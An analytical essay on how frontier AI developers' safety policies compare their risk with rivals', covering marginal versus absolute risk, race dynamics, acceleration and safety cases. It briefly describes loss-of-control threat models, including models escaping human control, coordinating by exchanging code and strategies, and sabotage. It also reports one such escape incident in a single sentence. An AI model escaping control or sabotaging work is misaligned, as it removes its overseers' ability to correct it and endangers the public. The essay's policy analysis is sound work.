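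A model met Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally capable models on the same day, either might be enough for an attacker. If one company withheld its model, the attacker could use the other, and the scenario would still occur. Under a literal reading, neither model is critical, although the scenario would not occur if both companies held back. Courts face a similar problem when several parties cause one harm. Williams and colleagues note that it was unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

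OpenAI attached the most conditions to adjusting its safeguards. It had to confirm rigorously that another developer had released such a model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim.

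The clauses have changed over time. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it replaced this with the broader clause in the table. It promised that if it used this clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind partly narrowed its position. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September and kept the clause on security. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, and the company added one in April 2025.

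Comparison with rivals now helps determine how far Anthropic's commitments go. It was previously an exception to them, under a clause for lowering required safeguards that the company has since removed. Version 3.4 of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, the company promises to maintain or improve its present protections against known chemical and biological weapons. It does not promise to follow all the industry recommendations alone, because it now regards the total risk as a collective problem.

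In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity says the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The 2024 clause supports this. But Williams and Freund describe the first policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and readers could easily have thought this commitment was firmer than it was.

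Comparison with rivals can also raise Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can. It will also make a significant effort to match any single safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to adopt, though not necessarily by delaying. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough about other companies to tell which of these situations applies.

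### What a company has to know about its rival

Williams and colleagues set out three things that a company relying on a competitor's lower standards has to establish, and describe what can go wrong at each step.

A company that wants to lower its safeguards because of a competitor's model must first determine that the model has crossed the capability threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company may have only public test results for a rival's model, and these can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If it overestimates the rival's model, it will lower its safeguards when no equally capable model exists. Companies could reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

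The company must then determine that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals may keep some safeguards secret, and others, such as steps taken before release, may not be visible in the model's behaviour. Different techniques can also give equivalent protection. Williams and colleagues observe that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, let alone a rival's.

Finally, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. It must decide how large an increase would be meaningful, then work out which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much, without causing such an increase. The frameworks do not explain how companies would carry out any of these steps.

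Errors at the three steps compound. A company with a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of being right at each step would be right at all three about 51 per cent of the time, if the chances are independent. The errors may also favour the company's interests, because competition and pride in its own work can lead it to underrate a rival's protections.

### When misuse would stay the same

Even if the company gets the first two steps right, the total risk from deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, stays the same only if further conditions hold. Williams and colleagues discuss three of these conditions.

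The attacker must know about the rival's weakly protected model, a condition Williams and colleagues call questionable. Someone who has heard only of a famous chatbot may not realise that a lesser-known model would answer the same questions. If the company behind the chatbot then removes its filters, it helps an attacker who would otherwise have failed.

The attacker must also be able to switch models easily. This is probably true in most cases, but another model may need expensive hardware or be hard to set up. Moving from a closed model to an open one could be especially difficult. An attacker who already uses one company's model may therefore gain a lot if that company weakens its safeguards.

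They consider the third condition unlikely to hold. It requires that having both models gives the attacker no advantage over having one. One model may be better at planning an experiment and another at writing the software for it. If a company compares only the models' overall scores, it will miss what someone could do with both.

All three conditions concern attackers who choose their tools. Accidental harm doesn't require anyone to choose a dangerous model, and it can grow with the number of users. If one company's chatbot gives harmful health advice or encourages suicide, a second company that lowers its safeguards adds to the risk by exposing its own users as well. Structural harms might also grow as more companies deploy such models.

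Models that escape human control raise a more severe version of the same problem. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, and two such models could double that probability. The models might also make each other's behaviour worse, by accident or by exchanging code and strategies.

The case for using a rival as the baseline is therefore strongest for misuse of a model whose weights are already public and widely known, and much weaker for accidents and loss of control. A company that applies the same clause to every threat ignores this difference.

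Williams and colleagues note that the EU Code of Practice appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how to secure the weights. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download a similar one. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company can use competitors as a baseline for safety measures.

A separate provision of the Code, on "similarly safe or safer" models, gives a company lighter duties for a model that is no riskier than a reference model. For example, the company may not have to bring in independent evaluators. It must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison and have no reasonable grounds to believe that that model's risks are unacceptable. A rival's badly protected model would not qualify, and a company will rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model to use it as the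 reference. The rival clauses, by contrast, allow a company to relax its safeguards when another model is dangerous.

### How standards fall

Williams and colleagues would be worried even if companies had perfect information about their rivals. If every company measures itself against its competitors, the least careful one can set the standard for the industry. In what they call a "race to the bottom", one company lowers its safeguards, others follow to avoid a disadvantage, and standards fall quickly.

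OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this down but may not prevent it. Suppose five companies each block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, then one drops to 60 per cent and the other four respond by dropping to 65. Each of the four is still more protective than the company it is comparing itself with, but it now lets through 35 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 1 per cent. Preventing this would depend mostly on OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk.

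Standards can also slip slowly, as in the series of five releases. Each company correctly judges that the risk it adds is small, but nobody notices the total. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't sense its water slowly heating. The Frontier Model Forum had warned of the same process a few months earlier, calling it "risk creep". A regulator that tracked the combined risk could detect what a company would miss by checking only its own additions.

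These arguments concern what could happen, and there are also pressures in the other direction. Strong safeguards can take money and time, but a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for later regulation. A visible decline in standards could provoke a public backlash. Williams and colleagues accept that it seems reasonable for a company to ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer, but they object that companies have not shown they can tell when that is true.

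The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would help with verification and keep any company that honored the commitment from falling below the rest, but the baseline itself could still be too low from the start.

### Small shares of a large danger

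Some critics would not let companies use marginal risk at all when many lives are at stake. A laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused because the laboratory next door is equally careless. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They find a partial exception in biology, where an extra laboratory working on a virus that many others already study may add relatively little risk, although those laboratories work under strict regulation.

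The critics also argue that marginal reasoning is less reassuring than it seems. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so if they contribute about equally to a risk, one company's share might be a third or a tenth of it. If the total chance of a catastrophe is unacceptable, a tenth of that chance may be too.

One reply is that the share can be much smaller when any one developer could cause the whole disaster. Suppose, as an invented and extreme example, that each of three developers independently has an 80 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe. Two of them already make it 96 per cent likely, and the third raises this to 99.2 per cent, an increase of only 3.2 percentage points. If each had a 1 per cent chance instead, the third would add almost a full point. If the developers use similar methods and so tend to succeed or fail together, the third adds less in both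 cases.

The reply corrects the arithmetic but makes marginal risk look worse as a safety standard. In the extreme example, each developer can truthfully report that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk, because the other two would already make catastrophe 96 per cent likely. The three figures sum to 9.6 points, so they leave out most of the 99.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, which would fall to zero if all three developers stopped.

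Others reply that safety-minded developers justify their work by the expectation that taking part will improve the outcome, not by its small marginal risk. Amodei, for example, argues that Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. This is also a claim about marginal effects, but it covers all of them, including the benefits. The company has to defend it with evidence about its own influence, and it isn't enough to point out that other companies are dangerous too.

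A company still needs to know the marginal risk to tell whether holding back would prevent any harm. But marginal risk is calculated by taking the conduct of all other companies as given, so it can't be used to assess a joint decision by several companies to stop or to adopt stronger safeguards.

### Anthropic's two verdicts

Anthropic promised to assess both marginal and absolute risk for every threat in its February 2026 Risk Report. It defined marginal risk as what its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. It defined absolute risk, unusually, as the risk across the industry if all AI developers had models and practices similar to its own. This differs from the risk the world actually faces, since other developers may be more or less careful than Anthropic.

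Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models contribute 1 unit of expected harm and four other developers contribute 4 units each. If the harms add up, the actual total is 17 and Anthropic's marginal risk is 1. Under Anthropic's definition, the absolute risk is 5, because all five companies would contribute 1 each. Anthropic could correctly call that absolute risk low even if the world was already quite dangerous.

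The definition is still useful because it tests whether a company's behaviour would be acceptable if everyone copied it, and a company cannot pass that test by pointing to worse competitors. In the example with three developers, each would have to report an absolute risk of 99.2 per cent.

For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged the risk low on both measures, with substantial uncertainty. The change of baseline didn't affect the verdict because Anthropic based its case on what Claude Opus 4.6 could not do. If a model cannot give much help with a new weapon, it adds little risk, and several companies offering similar models would probably not add much either. Anthropic aimed its strongest filters at known weapons and had not extended them to every use that might contribute to a new one.

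Outperforming people on a test shows that a model is capable, but not how much it would add to what an expert team could already do. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. This comparison made the model look more alarming, but when Anthropic had PhD-level experts work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus with the model's help, their protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more would count as evidence against a dangerous level of help.

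Marginal and absolute risk are more likely to diverge when a verdict depends on safeguards. Suppose only filters stop an Anthropic model from helping a novice make a known weapon. If a rival offers the same help without filters, Anthropic could remove its filters and report a fairly small marginal risk. If every developer did the same, the absolute risk would be high.

The August 2026 assessment also covered both absolute and marginal risk, according to Mowshowitz, who welcomes the practice. It revised the earlier verdict on known weapons, rating the risk in February as "low" instead of "very low".

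Anthropic's policy of July 2026 uses "absolute" in another sense. It requires the company to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards. This is the risk from Anthropic's own systems, not from an imagined industry of similar companies. Elsewhere, the policy refers to the absolute level of risk imposed across the industry by "AI systems such as ours", which is closer to the February definition. A reader who sees that absolute risk is "low" therefore has to check which sense Anthropic means.

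The policy also limits how Anthropic can use marginal risk. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk others already create. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and bases its decision to continue partly on marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

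If the marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. This makes it harder for executives to relax their standards without anyone else taking responsibility, though it doesn't make the comparison with rivals more accurate. The policy sets no test for what counts as a major role. In February the question did not arise for new weapons, because the risk was low even without the marginal argument.

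### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research also depends on a baseline, the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. The February policy described AI that could compress two years of progress at that pace into one. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double that pace, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

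In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but only offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help.

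In an invented example, capabilities once improved by 10 points a year at their fastest. The easy improvements have since run out, so the pace would now be 4 points a year without AI, but with AI it is still 10. Progress is therefore two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than its earlier peak, so the threshold is not met. To meet it, the pace would have to double to 20 points a year, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

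Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which faster progress produces better AI researchers, which speed up progress again. If the gains from AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same rate. Passages Mowshowitz quotes from the August assessment show that the company has in mind a scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. On this view, a doubling of the pace is an early warning of disaster.

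The historical baseline is useful if the concern is how much time society has to adapt, because people experience the actual pace of progress, not the pace they would have had without AI. It is less useful for measuring how much the company already depends on AI for its research. If the slowdown had a temporary cause, such as a chip shortage, progress could accelerate sharply once the shortage ended, and the threshold would have given no warning before then.

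A fixed baseline can be stricter or looser than one that moves. Holding the comparison for biological weapons at 2023 is stricter, because the threshold becomes easier to cross as AI tools improve. The research threshold requires beating a past record, so it becomes harder to cross if progress without AI is slowing down. Anthropic and METR disagree over the research threshold partly because of such measurements of speed.

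## Does the verdict include how other developers react?

Rivals react to what a company does. They may launch sooner, cut testing short or copy a technique, or they may find it easier to raise money once the company has shown that a product sells. Reactions that depend on the company's decision are consequences of that decision, but a company that uses a rival's model as its baseline treats the rival's behavior as fixed.

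Suppose, with invented numbers, that release is 3 units better than holding back if rivals don't react. But release might provoke a rival into launching a half-tested model, which would do 5 units of harm. If r is the probability of that reaction, release's net advantage is 3 − 5r, and the company should hold back if r is above 0.6. Reactions can also favour release, for example if the rival would copy a new safeguard. The company needs a separate forecast of the rival's behaviour for each option, because the states in a decision table must not depend on the choice.

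### A game with two developers

In another invented example, developers A and B each have a new model. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to release it now or hold it back for more safety work. Each cell gives the outcome's value to A, then to B.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A releases | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better for A by 2 in both cases, and B has the same payoffs. Both therefore release and get 3, although each would have preferred the 6 they would get if both waited, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

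Neither developer's assessment is wrong. Even if A knew for certain that B would release, A would still do better by releasing, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't help.

The answer can change if B sees A's decision before making its own. Let p be the probability that B holds back if A does, and q the probability that B holds back if A releases. A's expected value is 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p if it holds back, and 8q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 5q if it releases. Holding back is better only if p − q is more than 0.4, which means B must be over 40 percentage points more likely to hold back if A does than if A releases.

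A developer that treats its rival as fixed assumes that p equals q, and with these payoffs it will always release. If it instead expects the rival to follow its example, it assumes that p is near 1 and q is near 0, and it will hold back. Much of the argument over whether one company should pause alone is about how much larger p is than q.

### How an agreement changes the options

A binding agreement changes the payoffs. Suppose A and B agree to a penalty of 3 for anyone who releases early. Releasing alone is now worth 5 instead of 8, and releasing together is worth 0 instead of 3. Holding back is still worth 6 if the other developer also holds back and 1 if the other releases, so each developer now does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

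Any penalty above 2 would have this effect if violators were always caught. If inspectors catch only half of them, the penalty has to be above 4, because a developer will multiply it by the chance of being caught. Better monitoring can therefore allow a smaller penalty.

Each developer may be afraid to sign first, so they can agree that the contract takes effect only when both have signed. A developer that signs alone then still gets 3, and if both sign, each gets 6. A public promise to be careful is much less effective, unless the company would lose customers, staff or something else it values by breaking it.

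These payoffs include only the developers' gains and losses. Customers may lose if two companies agree to keep a harmless product off the market, which is one reason competition law restricts such agreements. The public may also want more caution than either company would choose, since most victims of an accident would be people outside both companies.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The teams choose how careful to be instead of only whether to release. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from the same range, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

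A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, while if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The second team's expected value would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, so overtaking is worthwhile if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake.

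In an invented example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill in winning the race. More surprisingly, information about capabilities can also increase it. Teams take the most care when they know neither their rivals' capabilities nor their own.

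The model leaves out several things that matter in the AI industry. It assumes that there is a single winner and that all the danger comes from that winner's haste. Teams can't speed one another up by spreading ideas or attracting investment, and no government can intervene. The teams also differ only in capability, so the model can't be used to test the claim that a race is safer when the most conscientious company takes part. It does support part of that claim, since a team with a long lead can be careful and still win.

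### What forecasters told OpenAI about GPT-4

OpenAI tried to predict such reactions before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes "acceleration risk", the company's concern that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring more advanced AI sooner.

OpenAI asked expert forecasters how changes to the GPT-4 release, including its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. In a separate analysis, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was most likely to have an international effect by increasing demand for competing products in other countries.

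OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it gave acceleration risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It did not wait the further six months. It also doubted how much a quiet launch could achieve, because publicity had recently proved hard to contain when people could easily try a new ability. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced in November 2022 as a modest research preview. OpenAI presented GPT-4 in a public livestream but withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety.

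Asking forecasters to compare several versions of the same release framed the problem well because it measured the difference between the options. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the predicted reductions or explain how it weighed them against the benefits of launching in March. OpenAI may have been right to go ahead if a six-month delay would have slowed rivals by only a week, but the case for waiting was much stronger if it would have slowed them by half a year.

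### Acceleration in Anthropic's Risk Report

In section 6 of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes three ways its work may help other developers build powerful AI sooner. They may train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation), which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. They may obtain Anthropic's trade secrets, or study Claude to learn how to improve their own models. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

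Anthropic could keep the direct risk from its own models low and still increase total risk if it speeds up developers with weaker safeguards. A limit on the harm Claude itself might do would not cover this increase.

The company isn't sure whether faster progress is bad overall. In a footnote it gives three reasons why acceleration could increase risk. Researchers would have less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. Developers would have less time to improve their safety practices by trial and error. Governments and the public would have less time to understand, adapt to and regulate AI.

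It also gives three reasons why acceleration could reduce risk. Faster progress might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might lead developers to build highly advanced AI with methods similar to today's, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to give a model dangerous goals. It might also mean that such AI arrives before computing hardware is so plentiful that even faster progress and a more unequal distribution of power would be possible.

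These arguments don't apply equally to every kind of acceleration. Distillation can help a developer in any country, so it could erode democracies' lead. And if it is safer for advanced AI to arrive while hardware is scarce, Anthropic's effect on the supply of hardware counts against the company. An assessor would have to judge each kind of acceleration separately, and might find that one reduces risk while another increases it.

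Anthropic counts as benefits only what it adds beyond the industry as a whole. It thinks it has to stay at the frontier for others to copy its safety practices. Anyone can propose a safeguard, but a frontier company can make it cheaper and show that a business can use it and still compete. Lawmakers may then be more willing to require it. Anthropic points out that alignment methods it developed are now widely used.

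Anthropic's influence on governments could be valuable even if no competitor copied its practices. The company adds that it doesn't want to stay at the frontier no matter what, but that losing its place there would mean losing an opportunity that would be hard to recreate.

Anthropic treats its competitors' reactions unevenly. It counts their copying of its safeguards as a benefit, but mentions their use of its work to build dangerous models sooner only as a caveat. Both are effects Anthropic has on the same competitors. The good reactions may well outweigh the bad ones, but Anthropic doesn't compare them.

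Anthropic writes in the body of the report, just before its favourable cost-benefit verdict, that the risk from each priority threat is low, although acceleration is "a difficult-to-analyze caveat". The executive summary, as it stood on 26 February 2026, gives the same conclusions without the caveat. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that Anthropic could not assess one of the main ways it might be increasing risk.

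According to Mowshowitz, the August 2026 report follows similar reasoning. It gives distillation its own subsection and discusses other developers' use of Claude to advance their AI work. The benefits it lists include the restricted release of Mythos Preview, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and support for state safety laws. Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz replies that the company cannot be objective about this, though he can see both sides and thinks much depends on how Anthropic will use its position. He adds that competitors push harder when they are behind, and he thinks Anthropic's lead has had a large effect of this kind on OpenAI.

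Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives a broader account of the good that Claude does. For example, security specialists have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The benefit is substantial, but some of those specialists might have found the same flaws with another company's model. To justify its place at the frontier, Anthropic would have to count only the flaws that would otherwise have gone unfixed or been fixed too late.

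### From firm promises to conditional ones

When Anthropic explained version 3 of its policy, published in February 2026, it described its old commitment as reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. It dropped that commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem.

Anthropic argues that society's safety depends on the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

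The argument treats the other developers' progress as largely independent of Anthropic's, but in its Risk Report of the same month the company says it may be speeding them up. Suppose competitors would build a dangerous system in 24 months if Anthropic stayed in the race, and in 30 months if it stopped. Stopping would give society six more months to prepare, but Anthropic would lose its influence over how developers built the system. A full comparison would weigh the six months against the lost influence, but the policy considers only the influence.

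The promises to delay described in the previous section are in Appendix A of the policy and do not cover every situation. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Other developers that have such a model, or soon will | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | Yes, until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead |
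| Some, and all can make a strong safety case | Yes, until it matches their overall risk reduction |
| Some, and at least one cannot | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell | No fixed promise; it uses its own judgement |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay. The lead that the first row requires may also be rare, since Amodei says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed their early warning threshold, but an outside opinion does not trigger these promises.

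Still, a promise to hold back if others do can help prevent a race. If A and B both made such a promise, and each could check that the other was keeping it, they could reach the outcome worth 6 to both. Anthropic hopes its commitments will work this way if other developers also invest in showing clearly that their models are safe. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even in situations that Appendix A does not cover.

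Companies have delayed training without waiting for their rivals. According to a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, OpenAI postponed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards after its models escaped in July. The letter asked whether Anthropic would do the same. In mid-August, Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic's own training delay came in late November, and Amodei attributed it to security and alignment work. These cases show that a leading developer can withstand a short pause, but they are poor evidence that one company's pause leads another to pause.

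### The case against staying in the race

Jacob Coxon, a critic of Anthropic's reasoning, resigned from the company as a researcher in September 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly. If several companies each believe they are the most responsible, each can conclude that it should win, and together they create the race they all fear.

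Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the independent AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbots do now. She saw the new policy as the company dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. In her view, the earlier promises were never as protective as they seemed.

The broadest attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that Anthropic itself says could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, led the campaign behind the statement. Six days later, Hiscott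 and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*, the group's newsletter, that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, also signed. Soares and Verdon can agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved even though they want opposite things from the industry.

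The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges is well supported, since a promise to delay that depends on competitors is weaker than one that doesn't. "Quietly" is harder to defend for version 3, because Anthropic published the change and explained its reasons in the introduction. The statement also doesn't address what would happen if Anthropic stopped. To refute the company's main argument, a critic would have to show that the world would be safer without Anthropic, either because its departure would slow other developers enough or because its influence on them is small enough.

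### Changing who decides

Anthropic says it too would prefer a general slowdown. In a report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, the company wrote of effectively slowing AI development, "we think that would likely be a good thing". If this is sincere, Anthropic is in the position of developer A, who prefers 6 to 3 but cannot get it by acting alone. Such a company can keep racing and, without contradicting itself, ask for a law that would make everyone slow down. A company that only wanted to look responsible could say the same thing, so support for particular rules is better evidence of sincerity than general statements.

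In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would require developers to publish test results for each risk category, and a risk report at least every six months. The company acknowledged that transparency alone would not be enough. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to control the speed of automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

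Amodei's essay of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

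Such a law would have a government make the comparison instead of a company, and the government can consider what would happen if every company under its authority waited, rather than if one waited while its competitors did not. A developer could then no longer defend a training run by saying that others would go ahead anyway, because the law could stop them too.

Anthropic's conduct gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. The company is trying a 14-day wait on its own, while Amodei proposes a wait at least four times as long for all developers. The two waits may not apply to exactly the same models, but a company can clearly accept much more delay when its competitors must accept it too.

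The law would work only if officials could check what companies were doing, and the fear of helping competitors makes this harder. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a sound reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would redact much the same material.

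Evaluators who work inside the companies could examine such evidence without publishing it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It has also begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that publishing such figures could be dangerous, because developers who learn that a rival is close behind may take more risks. A regulator could reduce that danger by collecting the figures from every developer and keeping the sensitive ones confidential.

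David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposes Amodei's approach. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports an earlier version of the objection, in which Sacks compared the idea to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn replies that many industries do well under safety regulation. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. The risk is real, because compulsory testing costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a law with too many exemptions would leave some competitors free to race.

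An American law would also leave many foreign developers free to continue. If they are close behind, the US government faces much the same choice as developer A, with countries in place of companies. If they are nine months behind and don't slow down, American companies could wait 90 days three times before losing the lead. American companies could wait longer if the foreign developers depend on copying them, because those developers would slow down too.

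## How far into the future does the assessment look?

Whether a 90-day wait is worthwhile depends partly on how far ahead an assessor looks. Waiting has immediate drawbacks, while much of the harm it might prevent is years away. The assessor has three periods to consider: how long the verdict should hold, how long people will use the model, and how long its effects will last.

In an invented example, a developer releases a model in March and plans to reassess it in September. Customers use the model for three years, and a power company uses it to write control software that is still running ten years later. The March verdict only has to hold until September, but an attacker might find a flaw in the software in its eighth year. An assessor who counted only the harm before September would miss that attack.

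### How long a verdict holds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Engineers already prepare them for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI and limits the argument to a "deployment window", the period during which a developer's AI systems operate in the setting the developer has described. The developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe in that window is below a limit, such as 0.1 per cent, and needs a new assessment to extend the window.

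A limit on the probability of a catastrophe means little unless it specifies a time window. If the chance is 0.1 per cent each month, it is about 1.2 per cent over a year and almost 6 per cent over five years. A developer that assesses one month at a time could pass all sixty assessments even if the five-year risk exceeds the limit.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to this work in their frameworks. Anthropic reassesses a model in regular Risk Reports for as long as customers can use it, but a verdict may become wrong before the next report.

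The evidence may also cover a shorter future period than the verdict has to. For its February verdict on automated research, Anthropic relied on a staff survey about the next three months, but the next report might not have appeared for six months.

Anthropic looks further ahead when it counts sabotage that could lead to a later catastrophe. But the requirement that Risk Reports cover deployed models stops applying to a model once Anthropic withdraws it, even if software the model wrote is still in use.

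### What can change after release

A model can become more dangerous after its assessment even if its weights stay the same. Users build scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools or helps it work through a task in steps, and they find new ways around its safeguards. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes the weights. Some future systems may also learn while in use. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that becomes able to help develop a biological weapon only after it has trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

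To show that a model is incapable of something dangerous, a developer has to allow for later improvements. Clymer and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task, or on a safe substitute, to see whether it still fails. The developer can also look for a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the task. If the model fails those too, a modest improvement in scaffolding is unlikely to make it dangerous.

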